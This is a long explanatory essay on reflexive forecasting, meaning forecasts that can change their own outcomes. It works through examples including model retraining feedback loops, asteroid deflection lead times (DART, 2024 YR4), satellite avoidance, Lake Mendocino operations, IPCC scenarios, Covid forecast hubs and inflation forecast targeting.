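To find out which later targets a forecast might affect, a forecaster needs to know how long the effects take. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a delay from past records. Its main example predicts weekly deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic, up to eight weeks ahead, from data on how much people moved around.

The method shifts the record of movement in time against the record of deaths to find the lag at which the two are most strongly correlated, positively or negatively. If deaths follow movement by three weeks, deaths eight weeks from now depend on movement five weeks from now. That movement hasn't been observed yet, so the method forecasts it first and then uses the result to forecast deaths.

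In the standard tests, this reduced average errors by 37.1% for Covid deaths and 12.8% for road traffic, compared with the same forecasting models trained the usual way. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the models as new data arrived, the reductions were 16.3% for Covid deaths and 18.9% for road traffic.

These results show that it helps to forecast how people will move, but not that forecasts caused the movement. The method measures the delay between movement and deaths, which is an effect delay, but not how long people took to respond to a forecast, because the data don't record which forecasts they saw. People may have stayed at home because hospitals were filling up or because a government ordered them to. To measure carry-over from forecasts, a researcher would also need the forecasts and the times when people received them.

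### When the world changes too

A new railway line could bring more visitors to the town whatever the tourist office publishes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, include such outside changes by treating the data as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t.

Here D(θ) is the part that responds to the predictive model, P_t is the part that changes for other reasons, and α_t is the share of the data that comes from P_t.

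A larger outside share makes feedback easier to control. In the notation used above, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most (1 − α_t) × εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1.5, retraining may never settle without outside data, but a 40% outside share lowers the bound to 0.9, so each retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. But outside changes can also move the stable model, so that each retrained model lags behind it.

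Lee and Zrnic tested this with credit records for 30,000 people and simulated responses. Retraining worked better if the outside part faded quickly when that part changed at random every round, but if it remained large when it stayed constant. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how large the outside part is and how quickly it changes.

This model has no memory of earlier forecasts, while the one by Brown and colleagues has memory but no outside change. The town could easily have both. Farina and Perdomo allow for this by letting the data depend in any way on every model used so far. They consider learning methods whose average error, over a long enough run, is no higher than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight and judged on the same data.

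That guarantee needs very few assumptions, but it doesn't limit how much forecasts influence outcomes. It compares models on the data that followed the actual forecasts, not on the data that other forecasts would have produced. The tourist office could pass the test with perfectly accurate estimates even if the coach companies responded to every one. Farina and Perdomo also point to worst cases in which a stable model has the highest possible error on the data it produces.

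### Retraining on data that forecasts have changed

Earlier forecasts can affect later ones through the training data, even if no one reads both. Suppose the hospital's model correctly forecasts a 30% risk of dangerously low blood pressure for each of 100 patients. Nurses treat them all because the risk is above 20%. The treatment prevents two-thirds of cases, so 10 patients develop it instead of 30. If the hospital retrains the model on these results without recording the treatment, the model will forecast a 10% risk for the next 100 similar patients. Nurses will leave them untreated, and 30 will develop it. Retraining on the latest results would raise the forecast to 30% again, and the cycle would repeat.

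*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the start of this cycle, in which successful treatment makes a good model seem to overestimate risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates the cycle with a real hospital model. The simulation adds treatments for patients the model flagged and represents successful treatment by changing some bad outcomes to good ones. As treatment becomes more common and more effective, the model's measured ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones falls sharply, although the model hasn't changed. A hospital that didn't account for the effect of treatment might replace a model that was working well.

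*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on data shaped by its earlier forecasts can remove useful signals from it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research in which naive updating made models worse.

The size of the problem depends partly on how many of the training cases the predictions affected. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses the *performative response rate*, m/n, where n is the number of people in a sample and m is the number who changed their behaviour because of the predictions. If 400 of 10,000 drivers changed their route because of a navigation app, the rate is 4%. A navigation company may be able to estimate this rate from its own records. A job centre that uses predictions to assign people to courses would find it harder, because someone who finds work after a course might have found it anyway.

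### What to check in a repeated forecast

A forecaster should first check whether the same people, or people who talk or trade with them, receive one forecast after another. If so, even the slowest responses can affect later outcomes. Someone who takes a month to react to a daily forecast can't affect the next day's outcome, but the forecaster will have released about 30 more forecasts by the time that person acts. The forecaster should also ask what regular readers have learned about the forecasting method, and whether they could profit by feeding it misleading data.

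The forecaster should identify the date from which forecasts could have influenced the training data, usually the release of the first forecast. Data from after that date may be affected by earlier forecasts even if no forecast could affect its own target. For each later case, the forecaster should keep the forecast, the time someone received it and any action they took. The data may still be affected after a gap of a few weeks. In the tourist town, if the estimates after the first error are accurate, the effect of that error takes about 22 weeks to fall to a tenth of its initial size.

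Finally, the forecaster should list every rule or program that acts when a forecast crosses a cutoff, along with its cutoff, its action and the date it came into use. The forecaster should pay most attention to forecasts close to a cutoff. If the hospital's nurses treat patients with forecasts above 20%, a change from 19% to 21% can decide whether a patient gets treatment, while a change from 5% to 7% has no immediate effect. Either change could still affect later patients if the hospital uses the forecasts to retrain the model or move the cutoff.

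## Longer lead times for physical targets

If an asteroid will hit Earth tomorrow, people can't prevent the impact any more than they can prevent an eclipse. If astronomers forecast the same impact twenty years ahead, a space agency might be able to stop it. A physical target becomes reflexive, meaning that the forecast can change the outcome, once the lead time is longer than the response time plus the effect delay. For asteroids, forecasters can calculate the effect delay from the laws of motion.

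### How a small push prevents an impact

An asteroid hits Earth only if both reach the same point at the same time. Earth travels a distance equal to its own radius in about three and a half minutes, so an asteroid that arrives a few minutes early or late can miss. *Mitigation strategy* (Carusi, Perozzi and Scholl, 2005) explains that changing an asteroid's speed also changes how long it takes to orbit the Sun, and the timing difference grows with each orbit.

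Suppose an asteroid moves at speed v on a circular orbit, and a push in its direction of travel raises its speed by a small amount ΔV. Its orbit becomes larger by a fraction 2ΔV/v, and the time it takes to complete an orbit rises by a fraction 3ΔV/v. After a time t, the asteroid is therefore behind its old schedule by a distance

d = 3 × ΔV × t.

Wie (2009), in *Astrodynamic Fundamentals for Deflecting Hazardous Near-Earth Objects*, derives the same result from the equations of motion. For example, an asteroid moving at 30 kilometres a second that gains 1 centimetre a second of speed takes about 32 seconds longer to complete each one-year orbit. It falls about 950 kilometres further behind where it would have been each year, and after seven years it is more than one Earth radius (6,371 kilometres) behind.

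If d is one Earth radius and t is one year, ΔV is 0.067 metres per second. This agrees with the approximation that Thomas Ahrens and Alan Harris proposed in the 1990s, which is 0.07 metres per second divided by the number of years of warning. Doubling the warning time halves the ΔV needed because the asteroid has twice as long to drift. The table compares their approximation with Wie's full formula for an asteroid on a circular one-year orbit.

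| Time from push to impact | Ahrens and Harris | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.6 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| 1 year | 7 cm/s | 6.7 cm/s |
| 10 years | 7 mm/s | 6.7 mm/s |

The approximation fails at 10 days because the factor of three comes from the change in the orbit, which takes time to have an effect. Over a few days, the push moves the asteroid roughly ΔV × t from where it would have been, where ΔV is the change in its velocity.

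Real orbits are not circular, and the push needed also depends on where the asteroid is in its orbit. Park and Mazanek calculated the push for hypothetical asteroids on elongated orbits in *Mission Functionality for Deflecting Earth-Crossing Asteroids/Comets*. Overall, it falls in inverse proportion to the warning time, but it rises and falls within each orbit. One asteroid with an orbit of 1.84 years needed a push of 2.5 centimetres per second one orbit before impact, while the approximation gives 3.8.

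A close pass by a planet before the impact makes a much larger difference. In *Required deflection impulses as a function of time before impact* (2019), Greenstreet and colleagues simulated 10,000 asteroids on course to hit Earth and found that some needed less than a tenth of the average push. Many of these would first pass close to a planet, whose gravity magnifies small changes in their path. The asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to Earth in 2029, once seemed to have a small chance of hitting it in 2036, though astronomers have since ruled that out. According to *Threat Mitigation*, preventing that impact would have taken a change in speed of about 5 centimetres per second after the 2029 pass, but as little as 0.5 millionths of a metre per second well before it.

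The same sensitivity makes the forecast harder. *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) notes that the asteroids easiest to deflect are also the hardest to identify as threats, because small errors in their measured orbits grow as quickly as the effects of small pushes.

### How long a deflection mission takes

NASA tested deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. The impact happened on 26 September 2022, according to *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026). It shortened Dimorphos's nearly 12-hour orbit by about 33 minutes, which corresponds to a change in speed of about 2.7 millimetres per second.

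By the approximation above, a change that small would take about 26 years to move an asteroid like Dimorphos, travelling alone, by one Earth radius. DART also changed the pair's path around the Sun, as *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) explains, but by far less, because Didymos is more than a hundred times heavier than Dimorphos. A Slashdot commenter (2026) put that change at about a hundredth of a millimetre per second, which would take thousands of years to move the pair by one Earth radius.

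NASA approved DART's preliminary design in June 2017 and launched the spacecraft in November 2021. It hit Dimorphos a little over five years after the approval. In an emergency NASA might work faster, especially if it already had a spacecraft in storage.

These figures give a rough minimum lead time for a smaller asteroid. An asteroid 61 metres wide has about a fifteenth of Dimorphos's volume, so the same collision might change its speed by about 4 centimetres per second. It would then need about 1.7 years to drift one Earth radius. Adding the five years and three months that DART took gives about seven years. This assumes the asteroid has the same density as Dimorphos, throws out debris in the same way and doesn't break apart.

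Deflecting larger asteroids takes more time or more spacecraft. Koenig and Chyba (2007), in *Impact Deflection of Potentially Hazardous Asteroids Using Current Launch Vehicles*, used the orbits of 795 known asteroids to calculate how many launches it would take to deflect them. If all of them were 250 metres wide, one spacecraft collision five years before the impact would deflect any of them. If they were a kilometre wide, ten launches would deflect 94% of them with 20 years to go, but two would be enough with 100 years.

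Those times run from the collision with the spacecraft, so the forecast must come earlier to leave time to build the spacecraft and wait for Earth and the asteroid to reach suitable positions. Koenig and Chyba put the chance of an opportunity good enough for their results at 60% within 10 years and 80% within 20. A forecast of a 250-metre asteroid might therefore need a lead time of 15 years or more, although more complicated flight paths could shorten the wait.

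Nuclear explosions would push an asteroid harder, but deflection would still require early warning. Ahrens and Harris (1992) concluded in *Near Earth asteroid orbit perturbation and fragmentation* that a practical deflection would have to reach the asteroid years to decades before impact.

### Hours of warning and years of warning

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2008 TC3 about 20 hours before it entered the atmosphere over Sudan. Making it miss Earth at that point would have required changing its speed by roughly 90 metres per second, more than 30,000 times the change DART achieved. The asteroid was only a few metres wide, and Harris, Boslough and colleagues (2015), in *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization*, report that it lost 99.9% of its mass in the atmosphere.

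Even days or weeks of warning of an asteroid impact would allow only an evacuation, according to Harris and colleagues. The forecast then can't change the impact, as with the storm in step one, but it can change the number of injuries. Nobody forecast the 20-metre asteroid that exploded near Chelyabinsk, Russia, on 15 February 2013. The blast wave reached the city about a minute and a half after the fireball was brightest. By then people had gone to their windows to look, and flying glass injured many of them. About 1,500 people needed treatment. A forecast released even a minute before the blast could have included a warning to stay away from windows.

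Astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024 and calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032, almost eight years later. The estimated probability passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The probability peaked at 3.1%. Further observations soon ruled out an impact on Earth, but by June 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Moon was 4.3%, according to Strickland's *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (2026).

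James Webb Space Telescope observations on 18 and 26 February 2026 ruled out an impact with the Moon as well. The new orbit takes the asteroid past the Moon at a distance of about 22,900 kilometres. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that the asteroid is about 61 metres wide and cannot hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

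The warning led astronomers to observe the asteroid more closely. Their observations changed the forecast, but the asteroid would have missed even without the warning. The warning could in principle have changed the outcome, because the eight-year lead time was slightly longer than the seven-year response time estimated above, but nobody tried to change the asteroid's orbit.

The margin was so small that a mission would have had to start almost immediately, when an impact was still very unlikely. If the threat to Earth had remained, space agencies might have wanted to wait for better observations. But astronomers expected to lose sight of the asteroid in spring 2025 and not see it again until 2028, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). By then only about four years would have remained, too few for a mission on DART's schedule.

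Published impact probabilities give the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody deflects it. Because these forecasts are conditional, a successful deflection would not prove them wrong, so they avoid one of the problems of reflexive targets.

### Satellite collision warnings

Satellite operators face the same problem on a scale of days. The formula d = 3 × ΔV × t also works for satellites in circular orbits around Earth, so a speed change of 1 centimetre per second moves a satellite about 2.6 kilometres along its path in a day. An operator who gets a warning several days ahead can therefore wait for better tracking data and still need only a very small manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

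Many operators move a satellite when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000. SpaceX, which acts at much lower probabilities, told American regulators that its Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2025, or almost 800 a day. Nearly all of those satellites would have been safe if they had not moved. Nobody can judge the warnings by counting collisions, because operators act on the most serious warnings.

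If neither object can manoeuvre, a forecast can't change whether they collide at any practical lead time. On 28 February 2024, NASA's TIMED satellite and a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2221, passed within about 20 metres of each other. Neither could change course, so people could only watch. When both objects can manoeuvre, the forecast needs to be conditional on each operator's plans, because two satellites that dodge independently could end up on a new collision course.

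### River forecasts and Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino is a reservoir in northern California that stores drinking water and protects towns downstream from floods. These aims conflict in winter, because a full reservoir has no room for floodwater. The dam's old rules required operators to keep part of the reservoir empty every winter, even if no storm was coming.

In the winter of 2019–20, the US Army Corps of Engineers let the operators use forecasts instead. They could keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra water (about 14 million cubic metres) as long as no large storm was forecast. If the forecast changed, they would release water to make room. By the end of the winter, the reservoir held about 19% more water than it would have under the old rules.

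The time needed to release the extra water sets the useful lead time. Releasing it would take about three days at an assumed rate of 57 cubic metres a second. A forecast issued one day before a storm could lead operators to release about a third of the water, while one issued five days before would leave time to release all of it.

The forecast affects the lake's level and the flow in the river below the dam, but not the rain or most of the water flowing into the lake. If forecasters predict a storm that then misses the area, the lake ends up lower because of the forecast. Anyone forecasting the river downstream therefore needs to know what the dam's operators will do, but the operators need a forecast before they can decide. A conditional forecast solves this by giving the river's height for each release they might make.

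### Why climate projections are conditional

Climate projections have much longer lead times, and governments, firms and households can all affect the outcome. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, therefore doesn't publish a single forecast of the temperature in 2100. It gives the warming that would follow from each of several scenarios for emissions. These are some of its best estimates from 2021, in degrees Celsius above the average for 1850–1900:

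| Emissions | 2021–2040 | 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Intermediate | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Very high | 1.6 | 4.4 |

In the first column, the choice of scenario hardly matters. Carbon dioxide from past emissions stays in the air, power stations and cars last for decades, and the oceans warm slowly. The effect delay is therefore long, so even a forecast that persuaded every government to cut emissions would barely change the average temperature of the next few years. By the end of the century, however, the scenarios differ by 3 degrees.

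A single forecast for 2100 would have to predict how governments will respond to climate forecasts, including that one. If it gave 2.7 degrees of warming, a reader couldn't tell whether the figure assumed large emissions cuts or showed that no further cuts were needed. A conditional forecast separates the physics from the politics and shows a government how much difference its choices would make, which is what it most needs to know.

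Researchers have disagreed about whether to give each emissions scenario a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that policymakers would otherwise guess the probabilities themselves, probably badly. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic replied that probabilities of the kind used in natural science don't suit scenarios that depend on human choices. Someone building a sea wall needs some idea of which emissions are likely, but a published probability could itself affect emissions, for example by convincing people that cuts are hopeless.

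The scenarios must also cover every important way of affecting the target. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a temperature projection based only on greenhouse gases would be too high.

### Why eclipses stay isolated

The Moon weighs more than ten trillion times as much as Dimorphos. If a spacecraft gave the Moon the same total push that DART gave Dimorphos, the Moon would move by only about two thousandths of a millimetre in a century. An eclipse forecast therefore cannot change the eclipse at any useful lead time.

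People slightly affect where an eclipse is visible. Ice melting near the poles spreads water towards the equator, which slows Earth's rotation, and over a century this could shift the Moon's shadow by several kilometres. But nobody will burn more or less coal because of an eclipse forecast, so the place where the shadow falls is still isolated from responses to the forecast.

### Weather beyond about two weeks

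Weather seems to reverse the pattern. Nobody can move a storm due in an hour, but almost anything people do today can affect which storms occur next month.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its present state grow into large ones. A disturbance that doubles 20 times becomes about a million times larger. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small disturbances double faster than large ones. Halving the errors in measurements of large weather systems might extend a forecast by a day or two, but halving them for single clouds might add less than an hour. If he is right, there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather on a particular day, however good the instruments are.

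Meteorologists usually put this limit at about two weeks, but it may be longer. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given a machine-learning weather model its best forecasts for 2020. With those conditions, the model's forecasts stayed skillful for more than 30 days. But they could find those conditions only because they already knew what the weather had been.

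Suppose a forecaster publishes a forecast today that it will rain in London in six weeks. Some readers move a picnic, and a few drive instead of walking. Their cars slightly change the temperature and movement of the air, and after six weeks this may have changed the weather everywhere. It might rain on the day because of the forecast. A different forecast would have led to different journeys and perhaps a dry day.

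That doesn't make rain more likely after one forecast than after the other. Imagine 100 possible states of today's atmosphere, all consistent with the measurements, and suppose that 40 of them lead to rain on the day if the forecaster publishes forecast A. If forecast B leads to unrelated weather with the same chance of rain, the typical result is:

| | Rain after B | Dry after B |
|---|---|---|
| Rain after A | 16 | 24 |
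| Dry after A | 24 | 36 |

In 48 of the 100 cases, whether it rains depends on which forecast is given. But the total number of cases with rain is 40 whichever forecast is given, so P(Y | do(F = A)) equals P(Y | do(F = B)), and the target is isolated by the definition given at the start. Similarly, shuffling a pack of cards once more usually changes the top card but doesn't make it more likely to be an ace.

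A forecast can therefore affect an outcome without changing its distribution. This is a problem for Biggs's counterfactual test, because almost any different belief that changed what people did might have led to different weather six weeks later. Showing that a forecast is self-fulfilling also requires showing that it made the predicted outcome more likely.

A forecaster can't use these effects to get a better score, because no one can tell whether a given forecast would bring rain or prevent it. The best available forecast is the usual frequency of rain at that time of year, adjusted for slow influences such as ocean temperatures.

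This kind of isolation depends on what people can calculate. Apophis was also very sensitive to small pushes, but astronomers could work out which way to push it. In computer experiments published in 2002, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman looked for small atmospheric changes that would move a simulated hurricane away from land. If someone could measure and compute the real atmosphere well enough to choose such changes, the weather would become reflexive at lead times where it is now isolated.

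A reaction to a forecast can also push the weather in a predictable direction. In 2014, researchers at Arizona State University estimated that heat from air conditioners raised night-time temperatures in parts of Phoenix by more than 1°C. If a forecast of a hot night leads residents to run their air conditioners harder, the extra heat makes the streets slightly hotter. That shifts the distribution of temperatures, so the target is weakly reflexive. Farmers who plant different crops because of a monsoon forecast may also change their harvest in a predictable direction, even if their effect on the rain is impossible to predict.

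## Longer lead times for social and economic targets

More notice gives people more ways to change the course of an epidemic or a rise in prices, as it does with an asteroid. But the size of people's reactions can't be calculated from a law of motion, and they respond to one another as well as to the forecast. This section starts with epidemics and inflation because researchers know roughly how long an action takes to affect the official figures.

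### Epidemic forecasts and the delays behind them

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from dozens of research teams, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. Its organisers combined them into an ensemble forecast, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in its public statements. Officials want such forecasts so that they can act on them. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, a paper on software for such projects, notes that forecasts can guide decisions such as how much intervention is needed to control a disease. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, warn that forecasts may therefore become part of a "feedback loop".

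If a forecast persuades people to stay at home from today, that loop affects reported cases first and reported deaths later. In 2020 an infected person typically took about five days to develop symptoms and several more to be tested and counted. Deaths usually came about three weeks after infection and were reported later still. Governments also take time to act. Germany's leaders, for example, agreed on a partial lockdown on 28 October 2020, and it began five days later. The table uses rough figures and allows a government one week to act.

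| Target | Effect delay | Earliest effect if people react at once | Earliest effect if a government reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | About 10 days | 10 days | 17 days |
| Reported deaths | About 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |

Changes in behaviour therefore have little effect on next week's cases but can alter cases four weeks ahead. For deaths, four weeks is near the longest lead time at which behaviour still has little effect, because most of the people who will die in that time have already caught the virus. Bracher and colleagues, who concentrated on one- and two-week forecasts for Germany and Poland, considered their three- and four-week forecasts of limited use. On these figures, that caution matters more for cases than for deaths.

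Some responses are faster. A hospital that opens more intensive care beds can save patients who are already ill. Worried people may get tested the next morning, which raises the number of reported cases without changing the number of infections.

### Accuracy from one week to twenty

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. They measured error with the weighted interval score, which extends absolute error to forecasts that give a range of values. Lower scores are better. Their baseline model predicted that deaths would stay at the latest weekly figure.

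| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Average error of the best model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

Across all the teams, error was about 76% higher for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead. Only two teams consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline over the first four weeks.

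The errors could have grown even if nobody reacted to the forecasts. The baseline's error nearly doubled too, and that model only repeated the latest count, so hardly anyone can have changed their plans because of it. Its error grew because deaths can change more in four weeks than in one. Mistakes about growth also compound. A forecaster who overestimates the weekly growth factor by 10% will be 10% too high after one week and 46% too high after four. Much of the increase in error also happened within four weeks, when a reaction had little time to affect deaths.

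The direction of the errors is more informative than their size. If forecasts of rising deaths had frightened people into staying at home, the forecasts should have been too high. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, which suggests that forecasters were slow to recognise changes in the trend. The forecasts may still have influenced behaviour, since deaths might have risen even further without them. To find out, researchers would have to compare outcomes after different forecasts in otherwise similar conditions.

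The Hub asked for "unconditional" forecasts, which should account for every way the future might change, including new policies. In principle, those changes include reactions to the forecasts themselves, so a perfect forecast would have been self-consistent. But most teams assumed a particular course for policy and behaviour, and only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing or similar habits would change.

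### Scenario projections months ahead

For longer periods, many of the same researchers switched from predicting what would happen to projecting what would happen under stated conditions, through the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020. Each round usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, making four scenarios. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less infectious variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed 14 public rounds, each covering 12 to 52 weeks. A later round, in June 2023, covered two years, according to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

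A scenario projection can miss because its scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong about what the scenario would lead to. Howerton and colleagues tried to separate these errors by scoring only the 31% of weeks in which a scenario had stayed close to reality. In those weeks the Hub's ensemble had 46% less error for cases than a model that assumed no change, and 58% less for deaths. Its error was still higher than that of forecasts made only four weeks ahead, by 48% for cases and about 100% for deaths. This comparison favours the scenarios, because the researchers chose the best-matching ones afterwards, whereas the four-week forecasters had only one attempt.

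The ensemble correctly identified just 24% of the increases in cases, hospital admissions and deaths. A long lead time would be most valuable before an increase, because hospitals and governments need time to prepare.

New variants were the main reason the scenarios became obsolete. Variants the modellers had not anticipated arrived an average of 22 weeks into the projection, with a median of 16. The modellers needed about five weeks to turn a set of scenarios into published results. In late 2021, the Omicron variant emerged during that period, so they cancelled the round.

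The scenarios are conditional forecasts, so a vaccination campaign that they prompt doesn't prove them wrong. Two rounds in 2022 compared ways of offering an updated booster vaccine and directly informed the decision that September to recommend it to a wide range of ages. Both vaccination assumptions in the last of the 14 rounds overestimated booster uptake, so a projection can affect a decision more than it affects the epidemic.

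This protection covers only the responses that the scenarios vary. In the summer of 2021, the projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although they had assumed a realistic range for how easily the variant spread. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including that people had become less careful when cases were low in early summer. A reassuring projection could also make people less careful, and a scenario about vaccines and variants would not account for that.

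### Inflation and the two-year delay

Central banks try to keep inflation near a target, often 2% a year, by changing the interest rate at which commercial banks borrow. A higher rate discourages spending, which later slows the rise in prices. Svensson's 1996 working paper *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, published as an article in 1997, presents a small model in which a rate change takes exactly two years to affect inflation.

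Let π(t) be inflation in year t, y(t) the percentage by which output is above its normal level, and i(t) the interest rate. Leaving out one further variable that Svensson includes, the model is

π(t+1) = π(t) + a·y(t) + ε(t+1)

y(t+1) = b·y(t) − c·[i(t) − π(t)] + η(t+1).

The terms ε and η are shocks that nobody can foresee. A rise in the interest rate this year reduces output next year, and the lower output reduces inflation the year after that.

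The first equation doesn't contain i(t), so the bank can't affect next year's inflation however good its forecast is. To find what it can affect, write the first equation for year t+2 and substitute for π(t+1) and y(t+1):

π(t+2) = (1 + ac)·π(t) + a(1 + b)·y(t) − ac·i(t) + shocks.

The bank wants to make the expected squared gap between inflation and the target as small as possible. That quantity has two parts:

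(forecast − target)² + variance of the shocks.

The second part comes from events after the bank has set the rate, so the bank can't reduce it. The bank can make the first part zero by choosing the interest rate at which its forecast for year t+2 equals the target. Next year it will do the same for year t+3.

The table uses invented values (a = 0.5, b = 0.5, c = 1) and a target of 2%. In this model an interest rate equal to inflation neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, so the third column shows what inflation would be if the bank did not act against it.

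| Conditions today | Inflation forecast, one year | Two years, no action | Rate the bank sets | Two years, with that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation 2%, output normal | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Inflation 2%, output 1% above normal | 2.5% | 2.75% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Inflation 3%, output normal | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Inflation 4%, output normal | 4% | 4% | 8% | 2% |

The two-year delay applies only to the central bank. Others can respond faster, as a forecaster would expect from step three. In June 2020 the German government announced a temporary cut in value-added tax, which lowered many prices from 1 July. Firms can also raise their prices within weeks if they expect their costs to rise. Reactions to a forecast of next year's inflation may therefore change the outcome even if the central bank's own reaction comes too late to do so.

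### What a forecast equal to the target conceals

The two-year forecast in the last column of the table is the same in every row, so a reader can't tell from it that the economy in the bottom row has a serious inflation problem and the one in the top row has none. The interest rates do differ, at 2% in the top row and 8% in the bottom. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a house at 20°C on both mild and freezing days, so you can tell how cold it was outside from the fuel bill but not from the indoor temperature.

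The forecast also gives little indication of how large its error might be. In November 2020 the Bank of England projected that inflation would be about 2% in two years. It reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. In Svensson's terms this was largely a shock within the delay, meaning that it came too late for the bank to offset. He argues that the public should hold a central bank responsible when its forecast misses the target, but not for such shocks.

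Real central banks usually care about employment and output as well as inflation. Svensson shows that such a bank brings its inflation forecast back to the target gradually, and more slowly the more weight it puts on output. A forecast of 2.6% therefore indicates some remaining inflationary pressure, but it also reflects the bank's own plans.

A central bank's plans matter even more to forecasts that reach beyond the delay. Svensson points out that a forecast for three or four years ahead depends on interest rates that the bank has not yet set. Two economists who agree about today's economy may publish different forecasts for year four because they expect different policies. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford writes that central banks such as those of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand base their projections on how they intend to control short-term interest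 rates. If a bank also publishes the intended rates, readers can work out how much inflation it thinks it has to prevent.

### When the central bank follows other people's forecasts

A central bank could use private forecasts instead of making its own. If private forecasters expected more than 2% inflation, it would raise interest rates until they expected 2%. Svensson mentions that the economists Robert Hall and Gregory Mankiw had recommended a similar approach that targeted growth in total spending.

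Suppose a central bank sets its interest rate to keep private forecasts of inflation at a 2% target. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, show that this is circular. If the policy worked perfectly, private forecasters would always predict 2%, whatever was happening in the economy, so the bank would learn nothing from them and wouldn't know when to change the rate. But if it didn't change the rate, inflation would miss the target and the 2% forecasts would be wrong. In their model, typically no set of forecasts and policies is consistent when the bank follows this rule strictly.

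A simplified example shows what happens as a bank gets closer to the strict rule. Suppose private forecasters can see a pressure that will add 1 percentage point to inflation, but the bank can't. The bank raises rates enough to remove φ points of inflation for each point by which it believes their forecast exceeds the target. The forecasters allow for this, so their forecast exceeds the target by 1/(1 + φ) points. Inflation exceeds the target by the same amount if the bank reads the forecast correctly. The last column shows the extra error if a faulty survey makes the forecast look 0.1 points higher or lower than it is.

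| Strength of the bank's reaction (φ) | Private forecast above target | Extra error in inflation from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 4 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 9 | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 99 | 0.01 points | 9.9 points |

A stronger reaction brings inflation closer to the target only if the bank can read the forecasts almost perfectly. At φ = 9, the signal the bank needs is no larger than the survey error.

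In a passage that Woolsey (2011) quotes, Bernanke and Woodford call it desirable for a central bank to keep private forecasts at 2%. But they object to using those forecasts as the guide to policy. They conclude that a bank needs its own model of how the economy works, which is also Svensson's solution. A bank that can estimate the pressure of 1 point directly can offset all of it, and private forecasts will equal the target without the bank having looked at them. Bernanke and Woodford also find that other rules based on private forecasts are prone to a different problem, where several paths for the economy are consistent with the same rule.

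Financial markets create a milder version of this difficulty. A central bank that announces its plans moves bond prices, and it may then consult those prices to find out what investors know. Morris and Shin (2005) warn that the bank may see "merely its own reflection" in those prices. They add that the dilemma would disappear if the bank already knew everything, because it would have nothing to learn from the market.

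### When a self-consistent forecast exists

A public forecast can affect the outcome and still be correct. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether someone who knew how people would react to a forecast could choose one that remained accurate after they reacted. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election polls.

Their answer can be illustrated with an invented potato market. In spring an agency publishes a forecast P of the autumn price, in euros per tonne. The higher the forecast, the more potatoes farmers plant and the lower the price turns out to be:

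R(P) = 300 − 0.5P.

A forecast of 300 leads to a price of 150, and a forecast of 100 leads to a price of 250. The self-consistent forecast is 200.

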